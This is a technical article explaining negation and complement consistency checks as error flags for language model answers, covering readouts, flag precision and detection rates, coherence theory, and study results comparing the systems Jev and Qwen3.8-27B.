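# Negation and complement checks as error flags for single language model answers

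## What a negation check is and how it is run

A negation check tests a language model's answers without an answer key. The tester asks the model whether a claim is true, separately asks the same model whether the claim's exact negation is true, and compares the answers. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the model should say yes exactly once. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, whether an albatross is an organism and whether an albatross is not an organism. It failed the check by answering "true" both times.

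Even a person who had never heard of albatrosses could tell that exactly one of those answers is wrong, but the comparison does not show which one. Here it is the answer about the negation. If the check had been running in the background, a user who only wanted to know whether an albatross is an organism would have seen a warning on a correct answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether such warnings fall mostly on wrong answers, how many wrong answers they catch and how many right ones they flag by mistake, and the results depend a good deal on how the check is run.

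### Running the check

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) built 480 question pairs from 160 items, each with three possible labels. Some items were sentence pairs and others were medical research questions. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", so the two questions differ by one word. They avoided the shorter "Is the label not X?" because a reader can take a negative question in English as a leading one. For example, someone who knows that an albatross is an organism may answer yes to "Is an albatross not an organism?" because they hear it as a rhetorical question. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), repeats the albatross case as an example of self-contradiction, but this ambiguity makes it weaker evidence than it seems.

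Each question then goes to the model in a separate request. A chat model that can see its earlier yes while it answers the negated question may simply make the second answer fit the first, and the comparison would then be poor evidence of how the model would have answered the negated question alone. Li and colleagues sent their questions separately for the main comparison. They also tried putting all ten questions about an item into one shuffled request on Jev, a commercial system from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. This did not change the average misfit between claim and negation. They ran that test only on Jev, so it does not show that questions can be bundled for a chat model, which writes its answers one after another.

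The next step is to turn the model's output into an answer. For a bare yes or no, Calanzone and colleagues take the most likely next token (a token is the short chunk of text, often a word, that a model produces at each step) and check it against a list of affirmative words, such as "yes" and "true", and a list of negative ones. If it is on neither list, they record the answer as undetermined, and the pair yields no verdict. They warn that the answer can depend heavily on the prompt's format, so they use several formats.

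A probability gives more information than a bare yes, and there are two common ways, called readouts, to get one from a model. The first-token readout uses the likelihoods that the model assigns to its next token. Li and colleagues collect the 100 most likely tokens, add up those that amount to "yes" and those that amount to "no", ignoring capitals and spaces, and rescale the two totals to sum to one. For example, if "Yes" has 0.50, "yes" has 0.10, "No" has 0.30, and unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.10, the total for yes is 0.60 out of 0.90, so the readout gives 0.67. In the stated readout, the model writes a probability for each answer as text, and the experimenter rescales those numbers in the same way. Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. When Li and colleagues put 960 questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 70% of the stated answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

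The choice of readout changes which answers the check flags. Across 480 pairs, the first-token readout of Qwen3.8-27B was "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. The stated readout was "no" to both in 10 and "yes" to both in 47. The model, items and questions were the same for both readouts.

The last step is to compare the two yes/no answers. They can combine in four ways, and the table below lists each one with probabilities that would produce it.

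| Answer to the claim | Answer to the negation | P(claim) | P(negation) | Sum minus one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.90 | 0.12 | +0.02 | answers fit |
| no | yes | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.05 | answers fit |
| yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.30 | same-side pair |
| no | no | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 | same-side pair |

A same-side pair is one where the model answers yes to both the claim and its negation, or no to both. The negation violation is |P(claim) + P(negation) − 1|, which is 0.40 for the last row. The signed violation is the same quantity without the absolute value. It is positive when the model gives too much probability to yes across the two questions and negative when it gives too little.

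These two tests can disagree. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45 give a yes and a no, which are consistent, but the violation is 0.40. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.51 give a same-side pair, but the violation is only 0.03 because the model was close to even on both questions. Anyone who wants to flag answers whose pairs fail the check must therefore decide whether to flag same-side pairs or violations above some cut-off.

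Many systems return slightly different numbers when asked the same question twice. A cut-off also has to be higher than the noise floor, which is the violation this variation would cause in an otherwise perfectly consistent system. Li and colleagues estimate it by asking every question twice. If a pair gives 0.70 and 0.36 the first time and 0.69 and 0.34 the second, the sums are 1.06 and 1.03. They divide the gap of 0.03 by √2, because the difference between two noisy sums has √2 times the spread of one noisy sum, which gives 0.021. Averaged over all pairs, Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its actual violation.

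However, repeating a question word for word does not catch sensitivity to phrasing. Li and colleagues worded the complement of each label both as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Although both wordings describe the same event, Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation violation. The study had no control that reworded the claim itself, and Li and colleagues accept that part of what they measured may be a reaction to wording.

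### Where the idea came from

The requirement that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one is much older than language models. Suppose a bettor treats the 0.70 and 0.60 in the table as fair prices for two tickets, one that pays 1 if the claim is true and one that pays 1 if the negation is true. The bettor buys both for 1.30, collects exactly 1 whichever is true, and loses 0.30. At prices of 0.20 and 0.40, the same bettor would sell both tickets for 0.60 and then owe 1, losing 0.40. The guaranteed loss equals the negation violation each time. Probabilities that obey the rules of probability are called coherent, whether or not they are accurate. Li and colleagues cite the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's *Theory of Probability* (1974) for the point that acting on incoherent probabilities exposes a person to a sure loss.

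In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze introduced negated probes for testing language models, which are factual test sentences with a "not" added. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Language models are not naysayers* that larger GPT-neo models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. A model may therefore fail a negation check because it misreads the "not", rather than because it lacks the knowledge.

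In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using logical rules to find mistakes where nobody has the right answers. They argued that even when a model makes better decisions than its human judges, and the judges cannot tell whether a given decision is correct, they can still notice when several decisions together break a rule. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records moving back and forth over time, although records can only improve. A negation check applies the simplest rule of this sort.

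### When two questions really are complements

Everything above assumes a complement pair, which is a claim and its exact negation. One of the two must be true and the other false, whatever the facts are. Many pairs that look like opposites don't meet this condition, and a model can then fail the check by answering correctly.

Questions about what follows from a text are the most common trap. Cheng and colleagues give a logic puzzle whose premises include that metals conduct electricity, that anything made of iron is metal and that nails are made of iron. The premises do not entail (that is, guarantee) that nails are expensive, and they do not entail that nails are not expensive, because none of them concerns price. A model asked about each entailment should therefore answer no both times. If it does, with a probability of yes near 0 each time, its violation is close to 1 and the check flags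 two correct answers. The standard format for such puzzles offers "unknown" as a third answer. The real complement negates the whole claim of entailment, as in "Is it true that the premises do not entail that nails are expensive?", and the correct answer to it is yes.

One item in Li and colleagues' study pairs a premise about screening in emergency departments with the hypothesis that routine screening has no impact on the prevention of substance abuse. Of 100 human annotators, 3 judged that the premise entails the hypothesis, 60 that it contradicts it, and 37 that it does neither. For those 37, the answer to both "Does the premise prove this?" and "Does the premise disprove this?" is no, so the two questions are not complements. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by defining all three labels in every question and stating that exactly one applies. "The label is not entailment" then covers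 both of the other labels, which makes it the complement of "The label is entailment."

Replacing a "not" with an opposite does not give an exact negation, because a statement and its opposite can both be false. Cheng and colleagues note that some work treats negation as a matter of antonyms, but a man of average height is neither tall nor short. Similarly, "all swans are white" and "no swans are white" are both false, and the exact negation of the first is "not all swans are white". Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, require the answer to a negated query to be the opposite of the answer to the original, and they form negations by swapping one entity for another, for instance Sorkh Qaleh for Hanoi. Two statements that name different places can both be false, so a swap alone does not produce an exact complement.

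False presuppositions are harder to spot because the grammar looks sound. "Did Einstein's second Nobel Prize come before 1930?" and "Did Einstein's second Nobel Prize not come before 1930?" both assume a prize he never won, so a careful respondent could say no to each. Rewriting the negation as "Is it true that Einstein did not win a second Nobel Prize before 1930?" fixes this, because the correct answer is then yes.

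Whoever writes the questions has to fix these problems, because a better model does not. A better model would answer no to both questions about expensive nails more reliably than a weak model would, and so get more false flags on such pairs.

### Measuring how good a flag is

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 200 wrong, and the check flags 150 answers, 90 of which are wrong. The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the check flags, is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The other 60 flagged answers are correct, so the check flags 7.5% of the 800 correct answers. "Wrong" here refers to the answer to the original claim, the one a user would see, so the albatross pair counts as a false flag.

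A system can also use the flag to decline to answer. If it withholds the 150 flagged answers, it answers 850 questions, for a coverage of 85%. Of those 850 answers, 110 are wrong, so its selective risk, the error rate on the questions it does answer, is 12.9%, down from 20%. Random flags would have had a precision of about 20% and left the error rate unchanged, so a precision figure means little without the model's ordinary error rate for comparison. The same check has much lower precision on a stronger model. If only 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the same 45% detection rate catches 18 of them, and false flags on 7.5% of the 960 right answers add 72 more, so precision falls to 20%.

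Studies of consistency usually report averages instead of these measures. Ghosh and colleagues average consistency over a batch of queries, and Li and colleagues report a mean violation and a share of same-side pairs. Such averages describe a whole model, while a user with a single answer wants to know whether a failed check makes that answer more likely to be wrong. A model can be more consistent on average and still have a less useful flag. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The first fails the check on 400 pairs, and 180 of those 400 answers are wrong. The second fails on 20 pairs, and 4 of those answers are wrong. The second model is far more consistent, but its flagged answers are wrong exactly as often as its answers in general, so its flag is worthless. The first model's flag catches 90% of its errors. Telling these cases apart requires known answers to the questions,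 which Li and colleagues' consistency checks deliberately do without.

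## What the check can and cannot prove about one answer

Every same-side pair contains exactly one wrong answer, because a claim and its exact negation have opposite truth values.

Most logical rules prove less than a negation check does. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used logical rules to look for mistakes in NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. One rule is that nothing is both a city and an animal. If NELL puts a phrase in both categories, at least one label is wrong, and both are wrong if the phrase is "bicycle". But exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so if a model gives the same answer to both, exactly one of its answers is wrong.

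If a model's answers to a claim and its negation contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. The check cannot show which one, because the same reasoning applies when the claim and the negation are swapped.

The check gives a minimum number of errors. In Li and colleagues' study, the first-token readout of Qwen3.8-27B produced 200 same-side pairs out of 480, so at least 200 of its 960 answers were wrong, or 21%. The stated readout produced 57 such pairs, so at least 6% of its answers were wrong. Jev answered yes twice in 31 pairs and no twice in one, so at least 3% of its answers were wrong. The true error rates are higher if a model got both answers wrong in some pairs, because those pairs pass the check.

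### How good the flag can be

A model answering a complement pair can get both answers right, only the claim wrong, only the negation wrong, or both wrong. The check flags the two cases with a single error. It misses the case where both answers are wrong, because saying no to a true claim and yes to its false negation, or the reverse, is consistent.

Let e1 be the share of claims that the model gets wrong, e2 the share of negations that it gets wrong, and c the share of pairs in which it gets both wrong. Then the model gets only the claim wrong in a share e1 − c of the pairs, and only the negation wrong in a share e2 − c. Everything else follows from this:

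- flagged = (e1 − c) + (e2 − c) = e1 + e2 − 2c
- detection rate = (e1 − c) / e1 = 1 − c/e1
- precision = (e1 − c) / (e1 + e2 − 2c)
- error rate among unflagged answers = c / (1 − flagged)

The last line holds because a wrong answer escapes the flag only if the model also gets the negation wrong.

If a model is equally likely to err on both forms (e1 = e2), the precision is (e1 − c) / (2e1 − 2c), which is one half however many errors the two forms share. A flagged answer is then as likely to be wrong as right, which is still useful to know about a model that is usually right.

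If the negated form is harder, precision falls below one half. Its maximum is e1/(e1 + e2), reached only when the two forms share no errors. Shared errors lower precision because they remove the same number of pairs from both flagged groups, so the smaller group loses a larger fraction. For example, with 100 wrong claims and 200 wrong negations in 1,000 pairs, and no overlap, the claim is wrong in 100 of the 300 flagged pairs. With 50 shared errors it is wrong in 50 of 200, and with 90 it is wrong in 10 of 120.

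The table below shows three cases. Each has 1,000 claims, and the model gets 100 of them wrong, so its ordinary error rate is 10%.

| Negations wrong | Wrong on both | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | Detection rate | Precision | Error rate among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 200 | 90 | 120 | 10 | 10% | 8.3% | 10.2% |

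The check catches the same 50 errors in the first two rows. The second model is worse at negation, so its users see 150 false warnings instead of 50. Each flag still carries some information, because 25% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

In the last row the flag is misleading, because flagged answers are wrong less often (8.3%) than unflagged ones (10.2%). The model nearly always repeats its mistakes about the claims when it answers the negations, so those mistakes pass the check, while most of the flags come from negations that it misread. For a model that gets fewer than half the claims wrong, the flag misleads when c is larger than e1(1 − e1 − e2)/(1 − 2e1). With these error rates, that means the model repeats at least 88 of every 100 errors on the claims when it answers the negations.

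If the errors on the two forms were independent, c would be e1 × e2. With 100 wrong claims and 200 wrong negations, only 20 errors would be shared, and the check would catch the other 80 wrong claims. A single model's errors are unlikely to be independent, since it draws on the same knowledge for both answers.

Precision can also be above one half, but only if the model makes fewer errors on the negated form. This might happen when the user's claim contains a "not", because the tester's negation then removes it. If the error counts in the second row are swapped, the model gets 200 claims and 100 negations wrong, including 50 cases where it gets both wrong. The check then flags 200 answers, of which 150 are wrong, so its precision is 75%.

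None of this helps a tester without an answer key, who can count the pairs that fail but cannot see e1, e2 or c. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in an earlier paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, studied the same problem for several classifiers answering the same yes/no question. They showed that two classifiers agree at a rate of 1 − e1 − e2 + 2c, which is one minus the flagged share above. In a negation check, the model's answer to the claim can be treated as one classifier and the reverse of its answer to the negation as the other. The observed agreement rate then gives one equation with three unknowns. If a tester sees 120 flags per 1,000 pairs, the model in the table's last row fits, but so does a model with 60 errors on each form and no overlap. The second model's flag has a precision of 50% and catches every error.

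Platanios, Blum and Mitchell could solve for the error rates exactly with three classifiers, as long as the classifiers made independent errors and did better than chance. Rewording the claim would not give a tester an independent third classifier, because a model that doesn't know a fact will probably get the reworded claim wrong too. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell also offer a method for dependent errors, which picks the solution with the least dependence among those that fit. On their data it came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. But their classifiers used different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase and the words around it. Two answers from one language model probably share far more errors, so a method that favours solutions with little dependence would tend to underestimate the model's error rates.

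### Yes twice and no twice

The direction of a failure gives a little more information about whether the answer is wrong. If a model says yes to both the claim and its negation, its answer to the claim is wrong exactly when the claim is false, and if it says no to both, exactly when the claim is true. So the precision of a flag depends on what share of the claims people ask about are true.

If a model says yes to every claim and its negation, and 700 of 1,000 claims are true, it gets 300 claims and 700 negations wrong, but never both in the same pair. The check flags all 1,000 answers. Its detection rate is 100%, but its precision is 30%, the same as the model's error rate on the claims. The flag therefore carries no information about which answers are wrong, and a system that withheld flagged answers would withhold all of them.

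The flag is very useful if the model falls back on the same habit only when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose it answers both forms correctly for 800 of the claims and says yes to both forms of the other 200, of which 140 are true. The check flags those 200 answers, and 60 of them are wrong, so the precision is again 30%. But the model's error rate across all the claims is 6%, so a flagged answer is five times as likely to be wrong as an average one, and every unflagged answer is right. If the model said no to both forms of the same 200 claims instead, it would get 140 of them wrong and the precision would be 70%.

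Different readouts of one model can fail in opposite directions. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-27B answered no twice on 196 pairs under the first-token readout and yes twice on 47 pairs under the stated readout. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so a third of the study's claims are true. If a third of the claims in the flagged pairs were also true, the answer to the claim would be wrong in about 65 of the 196 no-twice pairs, a precision of 33%, and in about 31 of the 47 yes-twice pairs, a precision of 67%. This is a rough guess, because flagged pairs are not a random sample and a model that knows anything about the items should be wrong less often. Still, the check's precision on one model could differ a lot between readouts.

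This also affects how well a measured precision carries over to new users. Suppose a model says yes to both a claim and its negation equally often for true and false claims, and each double yes is flagged as an error. On a test set where half the claims are true, the flags have a precision of 50%. If 90% of the claims that real users ask about are true, the precision drops to 10%, although the model has not changed.

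### What it means when the probabilities do not sum to one

A probability of 0.70 isn't right or wrong in the way that a yes is, so a violation instead proves that at least one of the model's two probabilities is off by some minimum amount. Suppose r is the best probability that anyone could give the claim on the available evidence. If the model gives the claim p and the negation q, its errors are |p − r| on the claim and |q − (1 − r)| on the negation. These errors add up to at least |p + q − 1|, the negation violation, so at least one of them is half the violation or more. If a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, the violation is 0.4 and at least one of the two probabilities is off by at least 0.2. But the whole error could be in either one. If r is 0.9, the claim's probability is exactly right, and if r is 0.5, the negation's probability is exactly right.

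The betting argument for coherence has the same limit. A bettor who treats p and q as fair prices will accept a pair of bets, called a Dutch book, that together lose an amount equal to the negation violation, whatever the truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet seems fair to the bettor and only the combination guarantees a loss. At prices of 0.70 and 0.60, the loss is 0.30, whether the sensible prices were 0.70 and 0.30 or 0.40 and 0.60.

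John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955: if a person's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The person can still lose a lot of money by being wrong about the world. The encyclopedia entry also notes that a bettor with incoherent prices may not lose money, because they can refuse to bet, and they are sure to gain if an opponent takes the other side of the same bets. So the guaranteed loss is a sign that something is wrong with the prices, but it doesn't measure how much harm they will do.

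Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a similar result about accuracy instead of money. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. This rule is proper, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say 0.60 and 0.2425 if they say 0.65. The absolute difference is not proper, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.60 and 0.47 for saying 0.65.

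Predd and colleagues show that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty however the facts turn out, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. Their proof covers every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up the penalties for the separate statements in a forecast. Later work extended the result to continuous rules that combine penalties in other ways, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with the weakest condition under which the result holds.

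With a complement pair and squared error, the proof is geometric. The pair is a point (p, q) in the plane. The perfect answer is (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these two points. Summed squared error is the squared distance from (p, q) to whichever end is correct. Subtracting (p + q − 1)/2 from each number moves (p, q) to the nearest point on the line. The move is at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance to either end falls by the squared length of the move, which is 2 × ((p + q − 1)/2)² = (p + q − 1)²/2.

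For the pair (0.9, 0.5), p + q − 1 is 0.4, so the nearest coherent pair is (0.7, 0.3). Replacing the original pair with this one should reduce the total squared error by 0.08 whether the answer is right or wrong, as the table shows.

| | Claim | Negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, before (0.9, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claim true, after (0.7, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Claim false, before (0.9, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
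| Claim false, after (0.7, 0.3) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

But only the first column matters to a user who asked only about the claim. If the claim is true, the correction made that answer worse by this measure, from 0.01 to 0.09, and the only improvement was on a question the user never asked. If the claim is false, the correction helped. Any correction of this kind moves the answer about the claim towards one truth value and away from the other, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a better answer to the original question.

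Whether the correction helps on average depends on the model. For example, a model might give a group of claims a probability of 0.9 and their negations 0.5, and the correction would lower the 0.9 to 0.7. This reduces the average squared error if fewer than 80% of those claims are true, because the true frequency is then closer to 0.7 than to 0.9. Measuring that frequency requires an answer key.

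### Violations near zero and one

So far, two violations of the same size count the same. The probability pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01), for a claim and its negation, both miss a sum of one by 0.10. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) argue in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that treating such violations alike is counter-intuitive in many applications. In the first pair, the two answers imply a 50% and a 60% chance that the claim is false. In the second, they imply 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference for somebody deciding whether to insure against the claim being false.

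Paleka and colleagues measure the violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. They assume a market that adjusts its prices as people trade, since a trader facing fixed prices could repeat the same winning bets forever. In this market, a trader who moves the price of a statement from a to b earns ln b − ln a if the statement is true, and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it is false. (These are natural logarithms.) The trader moves the claim's price from p to some x, and the negation's price from q to 1 − x, so that the prices become coherent. The total profit is:

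- if the claim is true: 2 ln x − ln p − ln(1 − q)
- if the claim is false: 2 ln(1 − x) − ln(1 − p) − ln q

Raising x increases the profit in the first case and reduces it in the second, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the x that makes the two equal. Setting them equal gives x/(1 − x) = √[p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)]. Putting this x back into either line gives the guaranteed profit, which Paleka and colleagues call the arbitrage metric:

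V = −2 ln( √[p(1 − q)] + √[(1 − p)q] )

For (0.5, 0.6), the trader moves the claim's price to about 0.45 and V is about 0.01. For (0.89, 0.01), the trader moves it to about 0.97 and V is about 0.06, more than five times as much. Near the ends of the scale, V can be higher even when the pair's sum is closer to one. The pair (0.95, 0.01) misses a sum of one by only 0.04, but its V is about 0.016, compared with 0.01 for (0.5, 0.6), which misses by 0.1.

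Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failing when V is at least 0.01. They chose this cut-off to correspond to giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election, and used the measure to score forecasts by several language models. For a single answer, though, V has the same limitation as the plain violation, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged.

The two methods also repair the pair (0.89, 0.01) differently. Moving to the nearest coherent pair puts the claim at 0.94, while the trader's best price puts it at 0.97. Each repair makes the pair coherent and guarantees an improvement under its own scoring rule, so the failed check shows that the numbers have to change but not what they should change to.

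### What passes the check

The check cannot detect an error that the model makes in both forms. Suppose a model has learned a popular myth and gives it probability 0.95 and its negation 0.05. The answers are consistent, the probabilities sum to one, no bettor can guarantee a profit, and V is zero. Yet the summed squared error of this pair is about 1.81, higher than the 1.06 of the incoherent pair (0.9, 0.5) on a false claim. This is compatible with Predd and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that some coherent pair has a lower error than the incoherent one. Many coherent pairs do not.

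The check cannot tell a model from its exact opposite. Reversing every answer a model gives turns each yes followed by no into a no followed by yes, and two matching answers still match. A model that is right about everything and a model that is wrong about everything therefore both pass every time. Platanios, Poon and colleagues encountered a version of this problem, in which reversing all the true answers and changing every error rate e to 1 − e fits the classifiers' outputs equally well. They handle this by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. That assumption seems safe for a language model on everyday questions, but it might not be on questions that attract myths and trick answers.

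A model can also pass the check with uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives 50% to every question passes the negation check. Li and colleagues note that, on their three-label items, a system that gives 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every complement satisfies all the rules they test. A model that gives 50% to both sides of a complement pair has a summed squared error of 0.5 whatever the truth is, which is better than a confident mistake and worse than even a modest lean in the right direction.

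If a model gives 0.5 to the claim that some enormous number is prime and 0.5 to the claim that it is not, it passes the negation check because the two probabilities sum to one. On a strict reading, however, the rules of probability require 1 or 0 for any mathematical statement, since it is either necessarily true or necessarily false, and anything in between exposes a bettor to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that an intermediate probability can still be more reasonable for a person who has no idea which it is. The negation check cannot settle that dispute, because it only tests whether the two probabilities sum to one.

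## How often models break the complement rule, and on which questions

The most complete figures on how often models fail the check come from Li and colleagues' September 2026 study comparing Jev with Qwen3.8-27B. Its 160 items are 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each pair, and 60 medical research questions from PubMedQA, which has expert labels. Both models answered all 480 complement pairs. Qwen answered them once through each readout, with reasoning turned off.

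| System and readout | Mean violation | Mean signed violation | Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | Yes twice | No twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first-token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |

Chance in the selection of items is unlikely to explain these differences. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean violation are 0.055 to 0.072 for Jev, 0.098 to 0.148 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 0.270 to 0.316 for its first-token probabilities. Variation between identical calls also explains little, since the noise floor is only 0.013 for Jev and was about 0.006 for Qwen's first-token probabilities on the 20 repeated items.

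The probabilities Qwen gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 1. On average, they add up to 0.74 with the first-token readout and 1.05 with the stated readout.

Jev and Qwen's stated readout have the same signed violation, but Jev often breaks the complement rule by a small amount, while Qwen's stated probabilities break it less often and by much more. This is because most of Qwen's stated probabilities are either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair like 0.95 and 0.05 sums to 1, a pair like 0.95 and 0.95 exceeds 1 by 0.90, and few pairs have errors between those sizes.

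### Confidence and double negatives

A system that gives extreme probabilities can look consistent merely because its answers have little room to move in one direction. An answer of 0.97, for example, can rise by only 0.03. To control for this, Li and colleagues selected the 253 pairs in which Jev's probability for the claim was within 0.10 of the one from Qwen's first-token readout. On those pairs, the mean violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. The gap of 0.229 was the same as in the full sample.

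Qwen was most consistent on double negatives, although a model might misread them. "The label is not contradiction" is a double negative because "contradiction" already means that a hypothesis is false, and the same goes for the label "negative" in the medical questions. Qwen's violations on these two labels were 0.105 and 0.114. When the experimenters dropped both labels, Qwen's first-token violation rose from 0.293 to 0.385, while Jev's fell slightly to 0.057. Qwen was least consistent on "entailment", with a violation of 0.477. On average, it gave "the label is entailment" a probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42, so the two added up to about 0.53 instead of 1.

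### Which of the two questions goes wrong

A single failed pair does not show which answer is wrong, but an average over many pairs can suggest it if the tester knows how many of the claims are true. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item here, so the probabilities should average one third for the three claims and two thirds for their negations, whichever label is correct. The table compares these targets with the systems' averages.

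| System and readout | "The label is X" (target 0.333) | "The label is not X" (target 0.667) | "The label is either Y or Z" (target 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.674 | 0.624 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.342 | 0.713 | not asked |
| Qwen, first-token | 0.238 | 0.498 | 0.435 |

Jev gives too much probability to the claims and about the right amount to the negations. Qwen's stated readout gives too much to the negations and about the right amount to the claims. The user sees only the answer to the claim, so Jev's lean towards yes affects what the user sees, while most of the lean in Qwen's stated readout affects the answer to the negation, which only the tester sees. These are averages, and a system that is right on average can be wrong on many individual pairs. Li and colleagues added this analysis after their main one and call it exploratory.

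Qwen's first-token readout gives too little probability to all three forms. The shortfall is largest for "either Y or Z", which contains no "not", so mishandling "not" can't be the whole reason for Qwen's failures. Mishandling "not" also distorts the signal in other ways that need separate treatment.

On these claims, Jev comes close to passing the negation check but clearly fails a check on the three labels together. Its probabilities for an item's three labels add up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. The excess of 0.047 per claim counts once in a complement pair but three times in this sum.

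### Which items produce the failures

Jev breaks the complement rule mostly on claims to which it gives a middling probability. Its mean violation was 0.142 when it gave the claim a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The 0.3 to 0.7 group also contained 22 of its 31 yes-twice pairs. A flag on Jev's answers would therefore mostly duplicate the information in the probability, since a user who sees 0.55 already knows that the answer is close to a coin toss.

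Qwen's first-token violations hardly depend on its confidence. They average 0.296 for the least confident claims, 0.333 for the middle group and 0.272 for the most confident. A flag could in principle add more here, because it would also mark confident answers. But in many of the confident violations, P(claim) is near 0 for "the label is X" and P(negation) is well below 1 for "the label is not X". If the label is not X, the flag warns the user about a correct answer.

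The experimenters also compared violations with human disagreement, measured as the entropy of the 100 human labels on each sentence pair. Entropy is 0 bits when all 100 people choose the same label and about 1.58 bits when they split evenly among the three labels. The item about screening in emergency departments has an entropy of 1.12 bits, close to the median of the sample. The rank correlation between an item's entropy and its violation was 0.45 for Qwen's first-token readout, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.60. For Jev it was 0.08, with an interval of −0.13 to 0.29, so there may be no link.

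Qwen's failures are thus more common on items that people disagree about. The flag might help identify ambiguous questions, but an answer on such an item can be marked wrong just because it differs from the majority view used as the reference label.

The two systems tend to fail on different pairs, so difficulty alone doesn't account for the failures. Their probabilities for the claims have a rank correlation of 0.87, but the sizes of their violations have a correlation of only 0.18.

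The size of the violation also varies with the subject of the questions. Jev's mean violation was 0.080 on the sentence pairs and 0.036 on the medical questions. Li and colleagues cite audits by others that found a violation of 0.016 on topic classification and 0.045 on a set of 48 judging examples.

The study does not compare violations with correctness in its main results or its four appendices, so it does not show whether the flagged answers were wrong. It reports accuracy only for whole systems. The label with the highest probability matched the reference label on 63.8% of items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout. Jev was also the more consistent system, but comparing two systems cannot show that a failed check identifies the wrong answers within either one. Both datasets have reference labels and the study's raw answers are public, so anyone could calculate the flag's detection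 rate and precision from them.

### Whether noise explains the failures

An older explanation is that incoherent probabilities are real estimates with noise added. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of events such as a rainy day in England in 2025. The answers broke the rules of probability in patterns that resembled human mistakes, and the larger models broke them less. To explain this, Zhu and Griffiths used the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment.

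In this model, a judge has an underlying probability θ for a claim, and these underlying probabilities obey all the rules. But the judge can't read θ directly. Instead, the judge draws N samples, each of which comes out true with probability θ, and counts the x that come out true. The judge then pulls the result towards one half by adding β imaginary cases on each side, which gives a judgment of (x + β)/(N + 2β). On average:

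- the judgment of the claim is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)
- the judgment of its negation is (N(1 − θ) + β)/(N + 2β)
- the two add up to (N + 2β)/(N + 2β) = 1

So the sum is right on average, even though each judgment is pulled towards the middle. Zhu and Griffiths' formula covers plain negations, although they did not ask their models about them.

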